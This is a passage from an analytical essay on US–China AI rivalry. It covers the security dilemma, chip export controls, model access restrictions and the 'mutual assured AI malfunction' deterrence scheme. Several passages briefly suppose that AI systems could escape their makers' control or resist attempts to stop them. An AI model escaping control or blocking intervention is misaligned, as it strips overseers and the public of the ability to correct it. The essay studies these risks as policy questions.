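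The states in these models also choose once, at the same moment. Real governments can watch each other and change course. That helps if verification lets them detect a breach early enough to respond, but it also gives them many chances to break a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect that a state might pause until extra safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. The pause could then end just as superintelligence came within reach.

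Finally, a country is not a single player, so a race that isn't worth the risk for the country could still appeal to the people who decide whether to enter it. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a policy whose benefits take decades to arrive. Those who make the decision may also expect to share in the gains from winning, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers.

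## Defensive measures and how rivals read them

A government that distrusts its rival but does not want an AI race can try to make itself harder to harm. It can guard its AI systems against theft, fix software vulnerabilities, or keep dangerous tools away from hostile users. A rival may see even these defensive measures as preparations for an attack.

### The security dilemma

The standard analysis of this problem is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). It begins with householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone but criminals. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

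The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Suppose one country spends $100 million on weapons, and each side can offset a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents of its own. The neighbour spends $50 million, the first country responds with $25 million, and the responses keep shrinking until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50 instead, the responses grow to $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and continue to rise. The balance also matters in a crisis, because even a peaceful state has a reason to strike early if the side that strikes first usually wins.

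The other variable is whether anyone can tell defensive moves from offensive ones. A fort cannot invade a neighbour, but a tank can defend or attack. If offensive and defensive weapons differ, peaceful states can recognise one another, get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban them. Jervis admits that the distinction is often unclear. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, a defensive weapon, to attack Israel in 1973. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not enter Germany and would rethink their foreign policies.

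Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive moves look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A milder dilemma: both sides can be fairly secure if neither demands too much |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable: nobody peaceful needs offensive weapons |

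Jervis thinks most periods of history were closest to the top right. Europe before the First World War resembled the top left, largely because its leaders misjudged the technology and expected whoever attacked first to win quickly. Trenches and machine guns instead gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory.

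### Where AI falls

Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell from offensive ones. The owner of a model that can find a flaw in a program can use it to repair the flaw or to break in through it, and the work is the same until the owner decides which to do. A rival can't learn what the owner has decided by counting the owner's data centres.

It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the balance will shift toward attack if the most advanced models cut attackers' costs faster than defenders'. Defenders can search their code for flaws before releasing it, which outsiders usually can't do. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance, since people use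 the term for how much damage attacks do, how hard they are, and how they affect the chance of conflict. It recommends pushing technology and policy toward defence whichever side is ahead. That is good advice for engineers, but it doesn't help a frightened government judge whether its rival would gain by striking first.

Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage already believes that attack will win. They also can't tell whether a foreign laboratory is trying to cure diseases or to disarm other countries. They would therefore place the contest over the most advanced models in the top left of the table. They may be wrong about the advantage, but the generals of 1914 also wrongly believed that attack would win, and they acted on that belief.

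### Grading the measures

The main defensive measures differ in how much they take away from a rival:

| Measure | What a rival loses | How threatening it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Almost nothing, if the work is public | Very low |
| Guarding model weights | The chance to steal them | Low |
| Hardening software | Ways to spy and to attack | Low if the repairs are public |
| Restricting who may use a model | A tool that others still have | Moderate |
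| Chip export controls | Computing power for its whole economy | High |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them from theft is the closest thing in AI to a purely defensive measure. It still leaves a rival that had planned to keep up by stealing worse off, and Katzke and Futerman feared that such a rival might turn to force.

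A developer can also take a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week linked to Chinese distillation. The Chinese commerce ministry disputes the American view that this is theft. In September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called distillation a common practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

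Protection against engineered diseases threatens almost nobody, because an air filter in a hospital can't infect anyone. But protection can also help an attacker. Jervis observed that criminals can wear bulletproof vests too. Secrecy therefore makes defensive measures look more threatening. If a state quietly vaccinated its soldiers against a rare germ, it would look as if it planned to release the germ. Publishing the vaccine's recipe would avoid that suspicion.

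Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a general programme of such measures in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Buterin argued that when defence is easy, people can protect themselves without handing power to a central protector. In the table of four situations, he wants to move the world from the left column to the right. The programme needs no treaty and gives a rival little to fear. But people must guess what form an attack will take, and a superintelligence might find one that nobody had prepared for.

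Restricting who can use a model is more divisive. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June Amodei wrote that the model had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity" that could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Giving defenders a head start makes sense if other developers will soon have similar models. But a foreign government whose companies are not on the list knows only that its rival's companies have a powerful hacking tool, and it can't check that they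 are using it to secure their software.

The American government then went much further. *卢特尼克致信曝光* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language article relaying Reuters, describes a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 12 June. He told the company to suspend exports of its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign countries and citizens because military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might exploit them. Anthropic shut off access worldwide. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts protested that the order hampered the fight against cyberattacks, and the government reportedly lifted it on 30 June. Attackers and defenders need the same tool, so the order had cut off friendly defenders as well as possible enemies.

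### The case for withholding chips

Governments have far more experience controlling chips than controlling models. The first Trump administration urged the Netherlands to stop China from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted advanced chips and much of the equipment for making them. In January 2026 the second Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quoted Amodei comparing such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

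Chips are an attractive target because China already has most of the other things it needs. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China had plenty of electricity and engineers and lagged meaningfully only in computing power. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

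On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked a proposal for AI companies to slow down with a request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan, 2026). Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

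The two proposals fit together because Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. In July, Chhabra put that lead at six to nine months. If controls widened it to 18 months, American companies could spend a year on safety and still be six months ahead. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most in geopolitics.

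A second argument for chip controls applies even if nobody slows down. Amodei warns that Chinese projects would take risks with the technology that American companies are trying to prevent. He adds that even if China kept control of its systems, it could use them to dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. Chip controls therefore seem to address both dangers for someone who fears both China and the technology.

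### The case against

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A better model can't defeat an army until people have mined the minerals, built the drones and organised the units that use them. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape its makers' control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is unfair, because Amodei considers both possibilities.

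Bauschard is more persuasive about how China might react. Like Katzke and Futerman, he fears that Beijing would act before an overwhelming American lead became permanent, perhaps by moving against Taiwan. Jervis had argued that a state that becomes safe by growing more powerful than everyone else does not reassure the others, because it can then exploit them without endangering itself. This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a wider gap makes a joint pause harder.

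People had much the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered that if the Russians got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Views on chip controls should likewise depend on how disastrous it would be for the United States to come second for a year or two. No margin is large enough if the first superintelligence decides the contest permanently, but the United States can be more relaxed if the lead keeps changing hands.

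Export controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and once it can, the United States will lose both its advantage and its bargaining power. *Sovereign by necessity?* places advanced AI within research on chokepoints, the hubs of global networks that states can use to coerce others. China has chokepoints too. Chhabra complained to the Senate that Beijing controls licences for the rare earths and magnets that the United States and its allies need. Beijing makes roughly the same complaint about American controls on chips.

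### Beijing's reply

On 14 September, ten days before the American and Chinese leaders were due to meet, the Chinese foreign ministry answered a question about Amodei's essay. Its spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

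Stan reported that the commerce ministry had also attacked Amodei's essay as further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. But the ministry had used almost the same words in its statement about distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay came out, so it was probably not replying to Amodei.

The Chinese experts quoted by People's Daily made more specific objections. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI down while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiang's objection is more serious because it challenges the plan itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, raised the same problem in comments to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing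 power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Two months later Washington adopted a version of what Amodei had asked for. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November a data centre has needed an American licence to use advanced chips if it provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

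In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the officials who issued the rule spoke of national security, American leadership and loopholes in existing restrictions. They did not present the rule as a safety measure or mention anyone losing control of AI. A Chinese official who saw it as an attempt to hold China back would have been reading it correctly. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion". This time the commerce ministry responded too. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes it as saying that the United States had departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and that China would take countermeasures if it persisted.

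So far the controls have not closed off talks. The commerce ministry's angry statement of 9 September also said that China was willing to discuss AI risks, and in November the ministry said it still hoped for consultation. But the controls may do subtler damage by feeding distrust of American safety proposals. When Anthropic published a policy paper in May, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. A Chinese official who wants to take an American safety proposal seriously has to persuade colleagues who read such articles.

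### What the controls have achieved

Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Multiplying the two gives a gap of several hundredfold in computing power produced, although the factor of four applies only to the best chips. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo in April 2025 that China was short of "key core technologies".

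A lead of six to nine months is surprisingly small given a production gap of that size. Chinese companies have evidently found other sources of computing power. Smugglers bring some chips into China, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the department's efforts to stop Chinese firms from remotely using advanced chips in other countries. Distillation also reduces the number of chips they need. Chhabra thought the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, so by his estimate it had halved the American lead. Export controls on chips don't directly prevent distillation.

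Researchers disagree about the longer-term effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited resources more efficiently. It also cites work from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which warns that Chinese firms are redesigning their products to avoid American parts. Another study from the same institute, covering thirty firms, found no harm to innovation from the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats any advantage from the controls as temporary and says their value depends on what that advantage does for security.

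Chhabra argued that critics should ask where the competition would stand if the controls had never existed. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened. China would probably have had fewer advanced chips than America even without the controls, because it started far behind in making them. The controls have probably slowed China somewhat. Whether they have lowered the risk of catastrophe depends on what America does with its lead.

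### Pairing protection with reassurance

During the Cold War, each superpower felt safe as long as it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A missile shield over one country's cities therefore threatened the other, because the shielded country might attack without fear of retaliation. Shielding missile silos did not pose this threat, and Jervis noted that some arms controllers favoured it while opposing shields for cities. He also suggested that the United States might give up some of its ability to hunt submarines to show Moscow that it was not threatening Soviet missiles at sea.

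Reassurance of this kind works when a state gives up something an aggressor would want to keep, the rival can see that it is gone, and the state is still safe without it. Software repairs can meet these conditions. An American agency might use a powerful model to find a thousand flaws in programs used in both the United States and China. It could keep the flaws secret, protecting its own networks while breaking into Chinese ones. If it reports them to the programs' makers instead, Chinese hospitals and power companies get the repairs too, Chinese engineers can confirm that the repairs work, and the agency loses a thousand ways into Chinese networks. The reassurance would be incomplete, since the agency could still withhold its fifty best flaws. The United States would also lose some useful intelligence.

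Chip controls are harder to make less threatening because China worries about how America will use its lead. A promise to use it kindly is easy to make, and a later president could break it. American policy on chips loosened and tightened again within 2026 alone. A more convincing offer would be to sell chips to any Chinese data centre that admitted inspectors, and to open American data centres to the same inspections. China could then see that the policy was aimed at unsupervised AI rather than at China. But a government can make this offer only if safety is its real purpose. Chhabra told the Senate that the main question was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible", which is incompatible with such an offer.

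Protection can also make agreements easier to reach. Jervis points out that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's trust game, mutual restraint was worth 5 and holding back alone was worth 0, and a state needed to be at least one-third confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If holding back alone is worth h instead, the required confidence is (1 − h)/(3 − h). If better security at power stations and laboratories limits the damage a cheat can do and raises h to 0.5, the state needs only 20% confidence. Chip controls may have the opposite effect on China. If being far behind would leave China unable to protect itself from America, its h might fall to −0.5, and it would need about 43% confidence in American restraint.

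## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers would be safer if their biggest AI projects stayed open to attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state would expect the others to sabotage any AI project it used to try to dominate them, so it wouldn't try. Security against theft could weaken this deterrent, because it usually keeps out saboteurs too.

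### How the scheme works

The argument starts from two dangers that a state would see in a rival's AI project. If the rival had sole control of superhuman AI scientists, it might design new weapons much faster than anyone else could respond. If the rival lost control of them, the first state would be in just as much danger. Fear of a rival and fear of the technology often lead to opposite policies, but here both are reasons to stop the rival's project.

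Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design the next generation of AIs with almost no human involvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also thought people would be especially likely to lose control of AI during a recursion.

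States can respond to a rival's AI project with escalating measures, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Moving up one step at a time gives the other side chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think states already have the means to sabotage AI projects, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and effort that a state in an AI race would rather spend on developing AI.

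It is unclear how much of this already exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in the same document they called it a dynamic that "may soon exist between major powers". A version for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* in TIME, includes only the forecast that it "will become the default regime". In early 2026, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, saw little sign of it. He wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

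MAIM is also a recommendation. Its supporters want states to tell one another which projects would provoke them, put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

### Preventive war and the commitment problem

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive action, against an attack that is about to begin, from preventive action, against a threat expected later. In 1967 Israel destroyed Egypt's air force while Egyptian troops were massing near the border. This is the usual example of pre-emption, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb. Many international lawyers accept pre-emption as self-defence, but few accept prevention.

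Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage of AI projects pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definition both are preventive, because a state that is building superintelligence may soon change the balance of power but is not yet attacking anyone. They would answer that waiting for an actual attack would mean waiting until resistance was hopeless. That is the standard defence of preventive war, and it depends on the forecast being right. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. They decided against it, China tested its bomb in October 1964, and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war.

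As Rendall and colleagues note, analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts of power as a cause of war. James Fearon explained in 1995 why such a shift could lead even sensible governments to fight. War is so destructive that both sides should normally prefer some peaceful bargain. But a bargain can fail because of what scholars call the commitment problem, in which one side is growing stronger and nothing will make it keep its word later.

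Suppose two equally strong states share influence worth 100, so that each has 50. A war would give each an even chance of taking everything, but each would lose 10 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 40 to each on average, and both prefer peace. Suppose also that one of them, the leader, will have superintelligence next year and could then take everything. The leader can promise to let its rival keep 50, and both would be better off if it kept that promise than if they fought. But next year the leader will have no reason to keep it. A rival that expects to end up with nothing will choose to fight now, for an average of 40.

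The result depends on how certain the rival is. Let r be the chance that waiting ends in the leader crushing it, and c the cost of war. Waiting is worth 50(1 − r) and fighting is worth 50 − c, so the rival should fight only if

r > c / 50

When c is 10, the rival fights if it thinks r is above 20%. When c is 40, it fights only if it thinks r is above 80%, and when c is above 50 it never fights. Nuclear weapons make war enormously costly, which may be why great powers have tolerated a good deal of fear. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, r is also lower than supporters of MAIM assume.

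The leader can try to lower r by reassuring its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two difficulties with this. A promise backed by money or reputation is credible only if the leader would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from dominance, and the gains from dominance might be almost unlimited. Governments also change, so a sincere promise from one president is little evidence of what the next will do. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems' behaviour, but this would reassure a rival only if it believed that nobody would rewrite those rules.

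But partial reassurance can be enough. Suppose the rival thinks the leader has a 40% chance of gaining decisive power. With a war cost of 10, it should fight only if it also thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to use that power to crush it. Modest evidence of restraint might bring its estimate below 50%. Delaney adds in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that another country's superintelligence need not be unacceptable in itself. If its owner could guarantee to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, those countries would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

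### Where the line lies

Deterrence means making an action less attractive by threatening to penalize anyone who takes it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for it. The other side must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain where it is. The deterring state must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The penalty must be larger than the gain, and the other side must care about both. Most theorists would add assurance, because a state that stops needs some confidence that its rival will leave it alone.

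Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research is too late a point to draw the line. An AI that writes software on its own doesn't cross it, but the same AI might soon be improving itself, leaving little time to respond. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could automate a little more each month without any single step seeming to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Even METR, with its access to Anthropic's data, couldn't be sure whether the July models had crossed a warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence service will know far less.

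Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to notice and disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat.

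Ambiguity about what would provoke a response probably deters some acts, such as taking down a power grid, where everyone can see when the line has been crossed. The automation of research may have no such visible moment. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to monitor, but states would have to give up or delay many harmless uses of AI.

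### Seeing it crossed

Jason Ross Arnold raised the problem of monitoring in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but satellites cannot detect better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's cheap but strong model had surprised them. Many laboratories work at several sites, and a breakthrough might be in use before anyone abroad understood it.

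Either a false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance and attack. Or American spies might miss a new design until it was too late. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first. Monitoring can make matters worse, because spying to check a rival's progress looks just like spying to steal its secrets.

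Most alarms could be false even if intelligence agencies detect most real bids for dominance. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid. Agencies would detect 90% of real bids, but would also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is then 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false. A government that understood this would respond to an alarm with questions or a small step, which is one good reason to have an escalation ladder.

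Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. Frightened states would spy on one another and consider attacks whatever the policy was called. They think MAIM helps because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state that threatens to punish a rival for crossing a line must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it, and it needs inspections to do that. The state could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which governments have reason to resist.

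The problem isn't entirely circular, because states could start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that ignorance is dangerous in any race. But a settled policy of sabotage makes a misreading more dangerous, because a government that misinterpreted a stockpile of chips might respond with sabotage, when otherwise it might just have spent more on its own AI.

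### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Even a clear breach might not lead to effective sabotage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could rebuild damaged data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Abecassis points out that developers save copies of their models during training and can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which it stopped AI development.

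RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made the same point about physical attacks in their 2025 commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr later summarised it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A project that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it.

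A state may also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore China's threats.

In the commitment problem, sabotage that costs c and works with probability q is worthwhile only when r × q is above c/50. If it has half the cost of the earlier war (c = 5) and an even chance of success, r must be above 20%, the same threshold as for the war, because the lower chance of success offsets the lower cost.

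Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that the threat of sabotage doesn't make stopping attractive, even if sabotage usually works. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If sabotage fails one time in five, a state that carries on has a 20% chance of getting what it wants, while a state that stops has none. To make stopping attractive, the attackers would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Abecassis notes that this would turn deterrence by denial, which makes an action fail, into deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor regret it. Deterrence by punishment is usually more dangerous.

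Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push developers towards safer ones. Fortifying a project would use up resources, and a state that fortified everything and refused to talk would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they fall well short of the original promise that nobody would dare to bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states would lose these milder options and could threaten projects only with missiles.

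### Whether restraint would pay

A threat to attack a project works only if it comes with a believable promise not to attack a state that stops. The vagueness that Hendrycks and Khoja defend weakens that promise, because a government that doesn't know what would trigger an attack can't be sure that limiting its work will keep it safe, and may hide the work instead.

The threatening state would also have to hold back its own AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that the United States would retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while rushing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were frightened enough to resort to sabotage, it would probably accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown. China is likely to accept such limits if it mainly fears losing control of the technology. If it mainly fears American dominance, its best outcome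 is to damage the American project and finish its own, and the United States would have no reason to believe its assurances.

### Nuclear deterrence compared

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named their scheme after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would still be able to destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney compared the two point by point, and most of their objections have a reply:

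| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | Too much AI progress, which is hard to define | A recursion is a usable line, and vague lines can deter |
| Warning | Satellites and radar detect missiles | Algorithms and abilities are hard to observe | Inspections can help |
| Attribution | Usually clear | An attacker may be able to hide | A risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
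| Timing | Punishes an attack after the fact | Stops a project before it succeeds | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation |
| Success | Almost certain | Uncertain | Delay and extra cost also help |
| Accidents | Weapons are inert until someone launches them | AI may escape its makers | Rivals then have another reason to intervene |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Few officials do so far | Norms will change as the danger becomes clear |

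The most important difference is timing. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can wait, because it can still retaliate afterwards. Petrov could treat the 1983 alarm as false without leaving the Soviet Union defenceless if he was wrong. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long permanently loses its chance to sabotage its rival, so it is under pressure to act on weak evidence. Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first. The RAND commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

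Hendrycks and Khoja say that they compared MAIM to nuclear deterrence only to explain the idea, and that nuclear deterrence has itself survived strains on its assumptions. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. Their reply addresses the objection that MAIM lacks some feature of nuclear deterrence, but not the pressure to strike early.

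Mazarr would rather have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, keep up in AI development, and make their data centres and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Supporters of MAIM see such fortification as a provocation.

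Who is right depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in thousands of small steps, with AI improving much faster in some fields than in others. If so, no single project can threaten a rival's survival, and better defences reduce tension. But if an intelligence explosion is possible, rivals would fear a fortified project most.

### How likely the scheme is

Delaney divides the prediction into three claims, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

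The figures are one researcher's judgement, and multiplying them treats the claims as more independent than they are, as Delaney partly acknowledges. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Still, a 25% chance is high enough that governments should not ignore MAIM, though it is too low to call MAIM the default.

### Hostile, defensive or cooperative?

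Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. Both descriptions could be true of the same act, but sabotage is adversarial in how it works, even when used in self-defence.

The arrangement as a whole is harder to classify as adversarial, defensive or cooperative. A threat that a state announces in advance, and accepts against its own projects, is very different from a secret plan for sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's projects clearly and disrupt them, and that states could deliberately increase both abilities. They would then be helping their rivals to monitor their data centres and be able to disrupt them. That is a rough form of cooperation, closer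 to arms control than to sabotage, and it would require much of the trust that MAIM is meant to do without.

Deterrence by sabotage would also weaken cybersecurity, the most purely defensive measure available. Delaney points out that people who want MAIM to work should not want laboratories to have the very best cybersecurity, since rivals need to be able to look inside and interfere. But security weak enough to let in a foreign government's saboteurs will probably let in its thieves too. One defender of MAIM, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, did not see this as a problem, arguing that stealing a model can count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. That would satisfy someone who fears only a rival's dominance, but not someone who fears the technology itself, because the theft would leave two governments with a system that neither may be able to control.

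Deterrence doesn't require both sides to agree about the technology. An American president who thought loss of control was a fantasy might still hold back if China's threats were believable. But nobody will make such threats unless they believe that superintelligence would be decisive. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. If they keep that view and turn out to be wrong, the United States could develop superintelligence without China ever threatening sabotage. And if the sceptics are in the leading country, they will see an attack on their data centres as an attack on their economy rather than an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, and may respond accordingly.

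## A treaty backed by force

States could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without any agreement, or they could sign a treaty that names the forbidden projects in advance and applies to everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known proposal for such a treaty, under which states would halt progress toward superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack anyone who defies the halt.

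### The TIME article

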